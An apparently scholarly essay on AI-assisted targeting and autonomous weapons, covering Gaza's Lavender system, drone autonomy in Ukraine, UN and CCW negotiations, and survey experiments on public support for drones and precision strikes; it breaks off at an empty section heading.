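In April 2024, the sister publications +972 and Local Call published the most detailed account of AI targeting, by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said it had listed as many as 37,000 people and was right about 90% of the time, though Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. Another system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), proposes buildings to target. According to an earlier +972 report, described in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, it generates targets "almost automatically".

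The officers said the 90% figure came from a manual check of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. If it held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked by mistake. The check tested only for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's ministries and police as well as an armed wing, so someone could be correctly marked without being a lawful target.

One officer told The Guardian that the length of the list kept changing because it depended on how strictly the army defined a Hamas operative. By loosening the definition, the army could add thousands of targets without learning anything new about them. Walzer described a similar American practice of counting every military-age man in a strike zone as a combatant, but software lets an army apply the looser definition to a whole population at once.

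Some errors may have come from how the Israeli army trained its systems. In its 2021 war in Gaza, it used AI that reportedly identified around 200 targets. The army had plenty of examples of real targets but had not kept the candidates its analysts rejected, according to a review discussed in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). A system trained without rejected cases has trouble learning to distinguish a militant from, say, a brother who phones him every day. Blaise Misztal, whose group wrote the review, hoped the army had since fixed the problem.

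Early in the war that began in October 2023, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or Lavender's reasons for marking someone, according to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake but miss a male civil defense worker.

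Abraham told Democracy Now! that the Israeli army used a program called "Where's Daddy?" to track people on the list and attack them at night, when they were at home with their families. Drone crews can use surveillance to wait until bystanders leave, but by Abraham's account the army used it to strike when bystanders were most likely to be there, because a man's home was the easiest place to find him.

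TRT World reports that, according to three officers, the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants to save more expensive weapons. One officer explained that the army would therefore not attack a junior militant who lived in a high-rise, because killing him there would have taken a more precise bomb.

The army also permitted more civilian deaths than before. In the first weeks of the war, it let officers kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, according to two officers in the +972 text that the AI Incident Database reproduces. It had previously allowed none. For a battalion or brigade commander, it several times approved killing more than 100 civilians. These figures are upper limits, so they don't show how many civilians died in a typical strike. But if the target is misidentified, the planner counts an innocent man's death as a military gain, and even a careful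 weighing of that gain against civilian harm is worthless.

### What Israel denies and what outsiders can check

The Israeli military (IDF) denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. It also said that it assesses expected civilian harm for each strike and that its pilots use unguided bombs with high precision. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the IDF's outright rejection of any "policy to kill tens of thousands of people".

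The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Both could be describing a database that combines sources and ranks people by their apparent ties to Hamas, which the army calls a tool for analysts and the officers call a machine that marks targets. The army could also require independent verification while officers under pressure spend only 20 seconds on it. The flat denial that any AI identifies militants is harder to accept, because the Guardian later reported on a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find new militants from information about known ones. He said that people made the decisions.

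Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli army was using in Gaza and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. This criticism of the method doesn't establish how many deaths the method caused. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense institute RUSI, concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody can fully check the competing claims without access to the systems. Outsiders who inspect a bomb crater and identify the dead still can't see why a name was on a target list, how long anyone looked at it or which names an officer removed.

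### Did faster target production mean more strikes?

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in a 2023 interview that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said its new system produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war, and that the army attacked half of them. The Guardian reported that Israel struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, compared with 5,000 to 6,000 in the whole 51-day war of 2014. The daily rate was about four times that of 2014.

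Even without AI, the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed roughly 1,200 people according to the Israeli government, would probably have led Israel to bomb much more heavily than it did in 2014. Its aims in 2014 were narrower and, if the officers are right, its limits on civilian deaths were stricter.

How much AI added depends on whether the military was short of targets or of the means to attack them. If an air force has spare aircraft and bombs but few known targets, finding targets faster leads almost directly to more strikes. If it already has more targets than it can attack, a longer list may only help it choose better ones. The officers' testimony suggests that the Israeli army was short of targets. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that one recalled superiors shouting "bring us more targets". It also quotes an officer describing the human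 role as "a stamp of approval".

Gaza is therefore fairly good evidence that AI can multiply strikes when commanders want more targets than their analysts can supply, but much weaker evidence that AI made them want more. The demand seems to have come from the 7 October attack and the government's war aims, and people set the limits on civilian deaths. Defenders of the system can also argue that without Lavender, an army under the same pressure would have bombed on even poorer intelligence. One officer who had lost people on 7 October thought that the machine's coldness made the work easier. That could mean that soldiers killed less often out of anger, as Arkin hoped robots would, or that they hesitated less before each killing.

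### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

In Ukraine, armies adopted autonomy mainly because radio links kept failing. Pilots usually steer small attack drones by live video, but jamming often cuts the link as a drone nears its target, and the drone then crashes or drifts. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle from a distance, and an onboard computer keeps it in the center of the camera's view until impact.

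Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. One or two drones could then achieve what had taken eight or nine. At those rates, an army with 1,000 drones would hit 700 to 800 targets instead of 100 to 200, so autonomy can multiply successful attacks even if commanders are no more willing to order them.

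Terminal guidance could help civilians, since a drone that reaches the truck its pilot marked is less dangerous to a nearby village than one that falls out of control, and the strike may replace an artillery barrage. But a pilot who has lost the link to the drone can't turn it away if a child runs up to the truck, and the software may switch to a similar vehicle. Neither army has published figures showing which effect is larger.

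Human control does not guarantee discrimination between civilians and combatants either. United Nations monitors counted 395 civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine through April 2025. Pilots of these drones typically see the target on live video, so many of them must have either misjudged what they saw or attacked civilians on purpose, and better guidance prevents neither.

Both sides have also controlled drones through thin fiber-optic cables, which carry video and commands without a radio signal that can be jammed. The cable keeps the pilot in control until impact but somewhat reduces the drone's range and maneuverability. Its popularity suggests that commanders wanted drones that would reach their targets, and used autonomy where it helped.

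Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, before either side had many drones of this kind, and Ukraine was defending its own territory. The war is therefore weak evidence about whether autonomy makes governments more willing to start wars. It is better evidence about what happens once a war has begun, when an army under constant jamming has a strong incentive to hand over more of each attack to software, even if it started with firm ideas about human control.

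Weapons that choose their own targets are harder to document. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select its own targets, but a country at war has reasons to exaggerate its enemy's weapons. Activists quoted in the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) believe that armies have used such drones in a few cases but not widely. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says autonomous weapons are "already a reality", but ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) reports that neither the ICRC nor the United Nations had confirmed their use on the battlefield.

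Part of the confusion about autonomous weapons comes from how the term is used. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) lists Ukraine, Lebanon and Iran among the places where autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", are spreading, but people still steer many drones.

### Iran and the school at Minab

The strike on the school in Minab, in the American war with Iran, is the best documented targeting failure of 2026, although AI's role in it remains unclear. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that his forces were using AI tools to sift data in seconds instead of hours or days, and that people would always make the final decision on what to strike.

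AI might have prevented this mistake or made it more likely. Software that compared the apparently outdated target list with recent satellite images could have detected the wall between the school and the naval base and flagged the site for an analyst to review. A system that took its targets from the same list would have repeated the error, and a reviewer with only seconds to check the target would probably have missed it. Without the Pentagon's full findings, outsiders can't tell whether any AI tool handled the school's entry. Either way, unchecked old data is a danger for any army that speeds up the rest of its targeting.

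### The American case for humanitarian benefits

The United States set out the humanitarian argument in a paper for a UN expert group, the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018). It lists five ways in which such technology could protect civilians:

- Munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves if they miss or outlast their purpose.
- AI can search surveillance video and alert commanders to civilians they would have overlooked.
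- Software can predict a weapon's effects in minutes instead of hours or days, so planners can choose a safer bomb or angle of attack.
- Weapons that find and track targets can use smaller charges. One missile then in development was meant to deliver a 10-pound warhead within a meter of its target.
- Robots can scout ahead of patrols, so that frightened soldiers have less need to fire back at once.

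Each of these could help, and a check like the second might have saved the school in Minab. But most of the examples are not strictly autonomous weapons. The paper reuses the laser-guided attack on the Thanh Hoa bridge and includes software that only advises planners. The argument about scouting robots depends on operator safety, not precision.

The American argument also compares each attack with a cruder version of the same attack, which leaves out the possibility that commanders will order enough extra attacks to pass the break-even point. The paper ends by urging states to encourage innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it.

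### Votes in New York and a veto in Geneva

In its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* of 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly expressed concern that such weapons could lower "the threshold for and escalation of conflicts". It also recognized that new technologies could help to protect civilians "in certain circumstances". The resolution does not weigh these effects against each other.

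Support for these resolutions has stayed high, but the United States has changed sides. In the 2023 committee vote, 164 states, including the United States, voted in favor, five voted against and eight abstained (*Large majority against killer robots*, 2023). The 2024 committee vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). In December 2025, the full Assembly voted 164 to 6, with seven abstentions. The United States and Israel joined Russia, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea in voting no, while China abstained (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). In 2026, 163 states backed the latest resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

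These resolutions are not binding. States are working on rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its expert group agreed on elements for a future instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding, the group's chair reported to delegates (United Nations (2026)). The ICRC had already called the draft elements a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

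The Red Cross and the United Nations want to restrict autonomous weapons but have not asked for a ban on all of them. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit those that target people and those whose effects humans can't adequately understand, predict or control, as Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Edwards also cites the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which counts 130 countries in favor of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

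The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was cut back. By Thursday evening, all of its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both had been removed.

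States agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and to decide later whether it will be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. JURIST attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition, as does Løvold, though he publishes his newsletter through Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules.

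Neither the humanitarian argument nor the threshold argument decided the matter. JURIST describes the central dispute as whether existing humanitarian law already regulates these weapons well enough. The United States preferred voluntary norms, Russia held that existing law was sufficient, and the consensus rule let either country block the other states.

The proposed limits also do little to address the threshold argument. Rules about human control govern how an army attacks but do not restrict how readily a government goes to war. A ban on weapons that target people might make war a little harder to start, because a state would still need soldiers or pilots to fight enemy infantry. But a treaty confined to weapons that select their own targets would not cover Lavender, because an officer approved each name.

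### The missing data

To show that autonomous weapons spare civilians, researchers would need to compare them with the weapons they replace in attacks on the same type of target, in the same kind of place and under the same rules. For each attack, they would need to know who or what identified the target, how long a person checked it, which munition the army used and how many civilian deaths it expected. Investigators would then have to visit a random sample of the sites, because armies and reporters are more likely to hear about some deaths than others. The records would also need to include attacks that the weapon or its operator broke off, because this restraint would otherwise go uncounted.

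Ukraine may already have some of the data needed to study the effects of terminal guidance. Its drone units upload video of their strikes to earn points toward new equipment. If some units received terminal guidance earlier than others because of delivery schedules, researchers could compare their results. However, the videos mostly show successful hits on military targets, so researchers would still need data on misses and civilian harm.

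To show that the technology multiplies attacks, researchers would need the number of targets proposed by analysts and software, and the numbers approved and rejected by commanders, before and after the technology arrived. Suppose analysts proposed 100 targets a month and commanders approved half. If software raises the number of proposals to 1,000 and commanders still approve half, strikes rise tenfold, and harm per strike would have to fall by 90% to keep total harm from rising. The commanders' threshold for approving a strike may not have changed in this case, but it has fallen if they start approving strikes on people they would once have rejected as too junior. Researchers would also need to know how many bombs and aircraft were available and what the enemy was doing.

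Even complete records of this kind would cover only wars already under way. Measuring how autonomous weapons affect decisions to start wars would require comparing many countries over many years, including crises in which a government had the weapons but did not go to war. There are too few confirmed uses to make that comparison yet.

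## Experiments on drones and precision with the public and with officers

Survey experiments can test the effects of precision and operator safety separately, which is rarely possible with evidence from real wars. They can show whether people accept force more readily when it spares bystanders, and whether they do so when it spares their own side's troops. However, they measure approval, not how often governments attack.

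### Four versions of one attack

In the summer of 2013, Walsh and Schulzke recruited Americans online and asked them about a planned attack on insurgent hideouts in Pakistan. The insurgents had attacked American troops in Afghanistan, and civilians lived near the hideouts. Each respondent read one of four versions of the story, chosen at random.

In one version, a drone would watch the hideouts by video, wait until no civilians were nearby, and fire accurate missiles. Respondents read that civilians had made up 3% of the people killed in similar attacks in 2012. Another version kept the accurate missiles and the 3% figure but replaced the drone with crewed aircraft. In the remaining two, crews would drop bombs with a larger blast from high altitude, and the pilots could not easily tell whether civilians were near. One of these versions gave the civilian share of deaths in similar attacks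 as 35%, and the other gave it as 50%.

Walsh and Schulzke based the 3% on the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's estimates but picked 35% because it was about ten times as high. In every version with a crew, respondents read that the insurgents could not hit the aircraft, so operator safety hardly varied. The expected harm to civilians varied greatly.

Respondents first said whether they approved of the plan. They then all learned that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians, and answered more questions. The table gives the average answers. Walsh and Schulzke recorded compensation on a nine-step scale from nothing to $40,000 or more, converted here into dollars.

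| | Drone, 3% | Crewed aircraft, 3% | Bombs, 35% | Bombs, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of the plan (1 = strongly approve, 4 = strongly disapprove) | 2.36 | 2.32 | 3.01 | 3.14 |
| Will civilians die? (1 = definitely, 6 = very probably not) | 3.63 | 3.56 | 2.40 | 1.97 |
| Surprise that they did (1 = very surprised, 5 = not at all) | 3.83 | 3.90 | 4.42 | 4.53 |
| Rise in dissatisfaction afterwards (5-point scale) | 0.63 | 0.59 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
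| Compensation for victims' families | $30,300 | $26,600 | $27,700 | $27,300 |

Before the attack, precision clearly raised approval. On average, respondents mildly disapproved of the bombing plans and rated the precise plans just on the approving side of the midpoint. Having a pilot on board made almost no difference. The precise crewed attack scored 0.69 points higher than the 35% bombing, nearly a quarter of the length of the scale, although both were safe for the crew. This is good evidence that precision can make a strike more acceptable to the public even when it does not make the attacker safer.

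The precise versions combined accurate missiles with a smaller risk to civilians, and the drone version also described operators who watched and waited, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of accuracy. Respondents may have approved of the care taken as much as the weapon.

After the attack, the pattern reversed. Respondents who had read about a precise strike became much less satisfied when they learned that civilians had died, while satisfaction hardly changed among those who had read about the bombing. Respondents also wanted to pay more to the families of people killed by the drone. The average amounts were all far above the roughly $2,500 that the United States has typically paid, but respondents had first read that other people suggested $20,000, which probably pulled their answers towards that figure.

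The change in satisfaction is more convincing than the results for compensation because it was nearly the same for both precise attacks. If precision makes people less forgiving of mistakes, the precise crewed attack should also have led to higher payments, but it did not. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that even a remote danger to the crew made respondents more forgiving. That is hard to reconcile with a story in which the insurgents couldn't hit the aircraft. Respondents who read about the precise crewed attack also thought an apology slightly more important than those who read about the bombing did.

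### A higher standard of comparison

Walsh and Schulzke explain the disappointment through counterfactual thinking, which means comparing what happened with what might have happened. They cite a study of Olympic athletes in which silver medalists were less happy than bronze medalists. The silver medalists compared themselves with the winner, while the bronze medalists compared themselves with people who had won nothing. In the same way, someone who expects a strike to spare civilians compares a strike that killed civilians with one that killed none. Someone who expects half of the dead to be civilians does not make that comparison.

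Precision also makes it easier to imagine how the deaths could have been avoided. Wind, which nobody can control, can carry an unguided bomb off course. But a drone's crew can watch the target until the last moment, so it is natural to think that somebody should have seen the civilians and called off the attack.

Walsh (2015), in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, also reported that respondents who had read about precision weapons tolerated civilian harm less than those who had read about other weapons, although the outcomes were identical. The design is so close to that of the 2013 experiment that the two results shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

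Satisfaction fell more after the precise strike than after the bombing, but approval of the precise strike started higher, so it did not necessarily end up less popular. The fall also occurs only if civilians die and the public finds out. If civilians die in one of ten precise strikes, the government has higher approval before all ten and disappoints the public once. Unless that failure attracts far more attention than the successes, precision probably increases approval overall.

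Political scientists have also suggested that each careful war makes the public more demanding about the next. The 2013 experiment doesn't test this, because it measured how people felt a few minutes after reading about a single attack, not whether they would support another one.

A real case suggests that civilian deaths from precise weapons do not always reduce public support for using force. In February 1991, two American laser-guided bombs hit a shelter in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad and killed several hundred civilians, including many children. The United States said that the building was a military command post. Johns and Davies, in *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*, recount that 92% of Americans in one poll knew about the attack, yet polls showed no drop in support for the war. Perhaps Americans in 1991 did not yet expect much of guided bombs. They may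 also have believed that their armed forces had taken care and that the deaths were an accident.

Another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments tested how people respond when they have reason to doubt that drone strikes will spare civilians. All respondents read about planned American drone strikes on insurgents in Yemen. Some read that the Americans were confident they could time the strikes to avoid civilians, and others read that the Americans could not be sure everyone they killed would be a combatant. In some versions the insurgents had targeted the United States, and in others they planned to attack only within Yemen.

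Doubt about who would die reduced the odds of a more favorable answer by about 72%, while learning that the insurgents did not threaten the United States reduced them by about 43%. Respondents therefore did not excuse careless targeting just because the enemy was more dangerous to them. Support fell further when they read that the strikes would violate international law, but less consistently when they read only that experts disagreed about the law, which is more common in real disputes over drones.

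### How many deaths matter?

Johns and Davies gave respondents numbers of civilian deaths rather than percentages, which don't show how many people will die. They ran four experiments, two in both the United States and Britain and two in Britain alone, with national samples of more than 2,000 people each. In all four, support was lower when more civilians died, although the effect was moderate.

One experiment measured support for air strikes on Iran's nuclear program that were expected to kill 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 civilians. Support fell noticeably between 50 and 500 deaths and again between 5,000 and 50,000, but not much between 500 and 5,000. If people really think this way, a weapon that cuts the toll from 500 to 50 gains its user more approval than one that cuts it from 5,000 to 500, even though the second saves ten times as many lives.

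Johns and Davies found that respondents reacted to the number of deaths in much the same way whether the attack would delay the Iranian program by ten years or by one. They had expected people to accept more deaths if the strikes were more effective. Calling the victims "ordinary Iranians" rather than "civilian casualties" also made little difference.

In another experiment, British respondents read a newspaper report of an air strike that had killed either 10 or 100 civilians. The report told the story of one victim, in some versions with a photograph. Respondents who read that 100 civilians had died thought the strike less justified but did not feel significantly more uncomfortable. People felt more uncomfortable when the victim was a woman rather than a man, but did not think the strike less justified. Upsetting pictures of individual victims may therefore do less to turn people against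 a war than campaigners hope.

Johns and Davies also compared how expected deaths among foreign civilians and British troops affected support. The expected toll ranged from 5 to 5,000, and each respondent read about only one of the two groups. At 5 or 10 deaths, support was the same for both groups. As the toll rose, support fell a little over half as fast for civilians as for troops, though the difference was only borderline significant. Support began to fall when expected civilian deaths reached around 100.

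The 2013 experiment suggests that making drone strikes more precise would raise approval noticeably, even though these results might imply little gain because most single strikes kill far fewer than 100 civilians. One explanation is that people judge a strike not only by how many civilians died but also by their share of the dead, which people take as a sign of whether the attacker was careful. Neither experiment varied the share and the number separately.

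In practice, people often don't learn how many civilians died. Johns and Davies found that the New York Times and the Washington Post mentioned civilian deaths in Iraq nearly as often as military ones, but with less detail and often with disputed figures or none. Their experiments therefore measure how the public could react to civilian deaths if it knew about them.

### Keeping one's own troops safe

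Walsh and Schulzke tested the effect of operator safety with a different story, in which the United States planned to attack al-Qaeda training camps in Yemen. Depending on their group, respondents read that the attack would use drones, bombs dropped from crewed aircraft, or paratroopers. The drone group read that no American personnel would be at risk, and the aircraft group read that the militants probably couldn't hit the planes. Walsh and Schulzke ran the experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and repeated it with 1,202 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs.

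Most respondents supported the attack whichever method they read about. In the representative sample, the odds of giving the strongest support were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones. For example, if half the people who read about drones gave the strongest support, about 42% of those who read about paratroopers would. The gap was somewhat larger in the online sample. Neither sample showed a statistically significant difference between drones and crewed aircraft.

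The respondents' predictions help explain the gap. People who read about paratroopers expected many more American casualties than those who read about drones, but the two groups gave similar estimates of civilian casualties and of the chance of success. This suggests that respondents preferred drones because drones kept Americans safe, and that the word "drone" does not by itself make people think of precision. In the 2013 experiment, precision increased approval after respondents read a detailed description of it.

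Walsh and Schulzke compared the two influences more directly by asking people to choose between pairs of attacks. They varied six features of each attack independently, including the weapon, the target, the objective and the likelihood of civilian casualties. The descriptions did not mention American casualties. People were less likely to choose an attack when it used ground troops instead of drones. Changing its purpose from fighting al-Qaeda to protecting oil shipments reduced support by about as much. A high risk of civilian casualties had a larger effect than either change.

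The risk to civilians can therefore matter more to the American public than whether drones or soldiers carry out the attack. But the size of each effect depends on what the researchers compare. A "high" risk of civilian deaths is vague, and some respondents may have imagined a massacre.

Republicans were more willing than Democrats to attack, with average ratings of 4.7 and 3.9 on a seven-point scale, but both groups preferred drones to ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke think this agreement helps explain why the drone campaign continued when Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush, and why Congress did little to oppose it.

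These effects are too small to make a very unpopular war popular, but they might matter when opinion is closely divided. In that case, crewed aircraft would be nearly as useful to a leader as drones, because Americans now think of all air attacks on insurgents as fairly safe for the attacker. They may stop thinking so if the United States fights a country with good air defenses.

### Do people stop looking for alternatives?

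If drones create moral hazard among the public, then when an attack puts no Americans at risk, people should care less about whether it is necessary. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a story about Iraqi troops defending an important bridge against militants. The United States planned to help the Iraqis with drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Half of the respondents read that the defense secretary had found the decision easy because the alternatives were unlikely to work, and the other half read that it had been difficult because the alternatives were likely to work.

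Good alternatives reduced support for every kind of attack, cutting the odds of a more favorable answer by about 49% for drones, 37% for crewed aircraft and 55% for ground troops. A strong version of the moral hazard argument predicts no fall for drones, and the experiment rules that out for this scenario. The smallest fall was for crewed aircraft, not drones, which doesn't fit the argument well either.

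The experiment doesn't rule out a weaker version of the claim, that alternatives matter somewhat less to people when drones are available, but they might not matter less at all. About 380 people read about each kind of attack, which is too few to measure small differences between the weapons, and the gap between drones and ground troops is less than half its standard error.

The alternatives in the story, dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops or flying in more of them, were also not peaceful. They would have left the fighting to Iraqis. The experiment shows that drones did not stop Americans from caring whether their own forces had to join a battle. It doesn't show whether people would choose a drone strike over negotiations or an arrest.

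More importantly, drones can lower the threshold for using force even if people care as much about alternatives as they do with troops. Suppose 50% of the public would support sending troops when the alternatives are poor and 35% when they are good. For drones, the figures are 60% and 45%. Good alternatives reduce support by 15 percentage points in both cases. But when good alternatives exist, a leader who wants at least 40% support could send drones, though not troops. Walsh and Schulzke found more support for drones than for troops in their other experiments, though the gap was probably smaller than in this example.

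The test also leaves out leaders, who may gain politically from a strike, as these respondents could not.

### What people read into the word "drone"

Walsh himself, writing with Jared McDonald, has objected that naming a weapon in such experiments also changes what respondents assume about the mission. Those who read about paratroopers may picture a long and dangerous war, while those who read about drones may picture one quick strike on a terrorist leader. If the first group is less supportive, the reason could be the war they imagined rather than the risk to the paratroopers in the story.

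Randomization makes the groups similar on average, but people in different groups may still imagine different attacks. Walsh and Schulzke checked what respondents assumed about American casualties, civilian casualties and success, and found that only the assumptions about American casualties differed much between drones and paratroopers. They did not check what respondents assumed about the length of the operation, its legality or the chance of a wider war.

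Researchers can leave respondents less to assume by stating more of the details. The experiment with pairs of attacks specified the objective, the target and the chance of success, and people still preferred drones to ground troops. Their preference is therefore less likely to come entirely from hidden assumptions, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from concern for soldiers' lives.

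The objection applies to precision too. People who read that civilians made up 3% of the dead may infer that the government has good intelligence, obeys the law and chooses important targets. In that case, the experiment measures the effect of a precise weapon used by a government people trust. A government known to use the same weapon carelessly might get much less benefit from it.

### Italy, Poland and Germany

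Americans might react unusually to drones because of their long war on terror or their memories of Vietnam. In *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025) adapted the American experiments for a 2022 survey of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. Respondents read the story about al-Qaeda in Yemen, in which the terrorists targeted the respondent's own country, which planned to strike back.

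On a scale from 1 (definitely do not attack) to 7 (definitely attack), average support for attacking was 3.77 with paratroopers and 4.00 with drones. The difference is statistically significant but very small. It came mostly from Poland and was not significant in Germany. Alparone and colleagues surveyed Italy twice, and the sample that better matched the population gave the clearer result.

A third group read the drone story with an added reminder that no military personnel would be at risk. This group thought military deaths were less likely, rating the likelihood 3.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.99 for drones without the reminder and 5.07 for paratroopers. But support rose only from 4.00 to 4.06, which was not a meaningful change.

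This result casts doubt on the idea that people like drones mainly because they protect soldiers, since making the protection more obvious should then have increased support. People may stop caring about further reductions in risk once it seems low enough. Alternatively, McDonald and Walsh may be right that "paratroopers" suggests a different and less attractive mission. Alparone and colleagues think that fear of military casualties may matter more in the United States, though they would need to run the same experiment there to find out.

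Two more groups read warnings as well as the reminder. One warning was that drone strikes had often killed civilians. The other was that the targets behaved like terrorists, for example by meeting community elders, but might not be confirmed terrorists. Both warnings reduced support by more than drones had increased it. The warning about civilian casualties lowered support by 0.27 standard deviations, whereas replacing paratroopers with drones had raised it by 0.11. Alparone and colleagues describe the drop as more than one point on the seven-point scale, but 0.27 standard deviations implies only a little over half a point.

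Even a half-point drop would leave drones less popular than paratroopers. That comparison is unfair to drones because nobody in the paratrooper group read a warning about civilians, and soldiers on the ground kill civilians too. The fairer conclusion is that a government can't rely on the popularity of drones if people believe that strikes kill bystanders or the wrong men. Europeans were much like Americans in this respect.

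Nearly all of these scenarios involve terrorists or insurgents, whom the public tends to support attacking and who can rarely strike back. The results may not apply to a war against another state, where people would have more reason to fear retaliation.

### When someone shoots the drone down

Leaders and their military advisers know more than the public, have different responsibilities and often decide in groups. Most earlier research on drones was about whether they make the use of force more likely. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, studied what happens after drones are used. He ran wargames in which teams of national security professionals faced the same crisis, except that the enemy shot down a drone in some games and a crewed aircraft in others.

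The players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames included senior military officers, according to *The Remote Revolution*, a report by Boston University's Pardee School on a talk he gave. Every team that had lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, but no team that had lost a drone proposed a retaliatory strike. Lin-Greenberg also ran a survey experiment to check the findings of the wargames.

A wargame is more realistic than a questionnaire in some ways, because players have professional experience, argue with one another and have to agree on a plan. But they also know that nobody will die if they choose badly. Members of a team influence each other, so each team provides only one independent result, and even a large wargame has few teams. Even so, if every team in one group made a choice that no team in the other group made, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance unless each group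 had only two or three teams.

In June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) argues that a wider war did not follow because the aircraft was a drone. Donald Trump's explanation partly supports this. He said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which was not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned aircraft.

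However, Trump had first approved the strike, whereas none of the wargame teams that lost a drone proposed one. He may also have canceled it for other reasons, such as wanting to avoid another war in the Middle East. The case shows that losing a drone can give a leader a reason to stop but can also bring two countries close to fighting.

The wargames tested how players responded to a loss, not whether they would have attacked in the first place. They therefore support Lin-Greenberg's claim that drones limit escalation, but not his claim that states with drones use force more often. They have no bearing on precision either.

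The public and the officers were answering different questions, so their responses don't necessarily conflict. Walsh and Schulzke's respondents, who were asked about attacks on insurgents, hardly distinguished between drones and crewed aircraft. Before such an attack, most people assume that an American pilot will come home. Lin-Greenberg's players were responding to an enemy that had shot down an aircraft, and whether they chose to strike depended on whether it had a crew. When a crewed aircraft is shot down, the pilot may be dead or a prisoner. The public might well react as the officers did in that situation.

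### Presidents and soldiers on the ground

Averages across many people can hide large differences between the few who make the decisions. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider argued in 2017 that presidents' differing attitudes to risk help explain when they choose unmanned weapons. A president who worries most about American casualties might see a drone as a chance to act, while one who worries most about failure, or about being drawn into a war, has much less reason to be reassured by the absence of a pilot on board.

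If this is right, there may be no single answer to how much drones lower the threshold for using force. The same aircraft could lead one president to attack more often and make little difference to another. The theory is hard to test because very few presidents have had armed drones, each faced different enemies, and researchers cannot randomly assign presidents to crises.

Macdonald and Schneider also surveyed American military personnel who direct air strikes from the ground. These people work close to the fighting, and many are not officers. In a 2019 article, Macdonald and Schneider reported that these personnel trusted a pilot overhead more than a drone and tended to prefer crewed aircraft, especially when friendly troops were under fire.

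The public, by contrast, on average liked drones at least as much as crewed aircraft. The difference probably reflects who is in danger. A voter concerned about American casualties may favor a drone because it puts no pilot at risk. A soldier calling in a strike a few hundred meters from his own position knows that an error could kill him and the people beside him, so he has a strong interest in discrimination and very little in the safety of an operator thousands of miles away.

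## Experiments on nuclear and autonomous weapons

Most people accept drones and guided bombs in at least some circumstances, but many object to nuclear and autonomous weapons before they hear what a particular strike would do. These weapons are therefore a harder test of whether sparing civilians makes force acceptable. If people object mainly because of the harm they expect, they should accept a version that spares more civilians, but a lower death toll may make little difference if they object for another reason, such as horror of radiation or of machines that kill.

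### Taboo or calculation?

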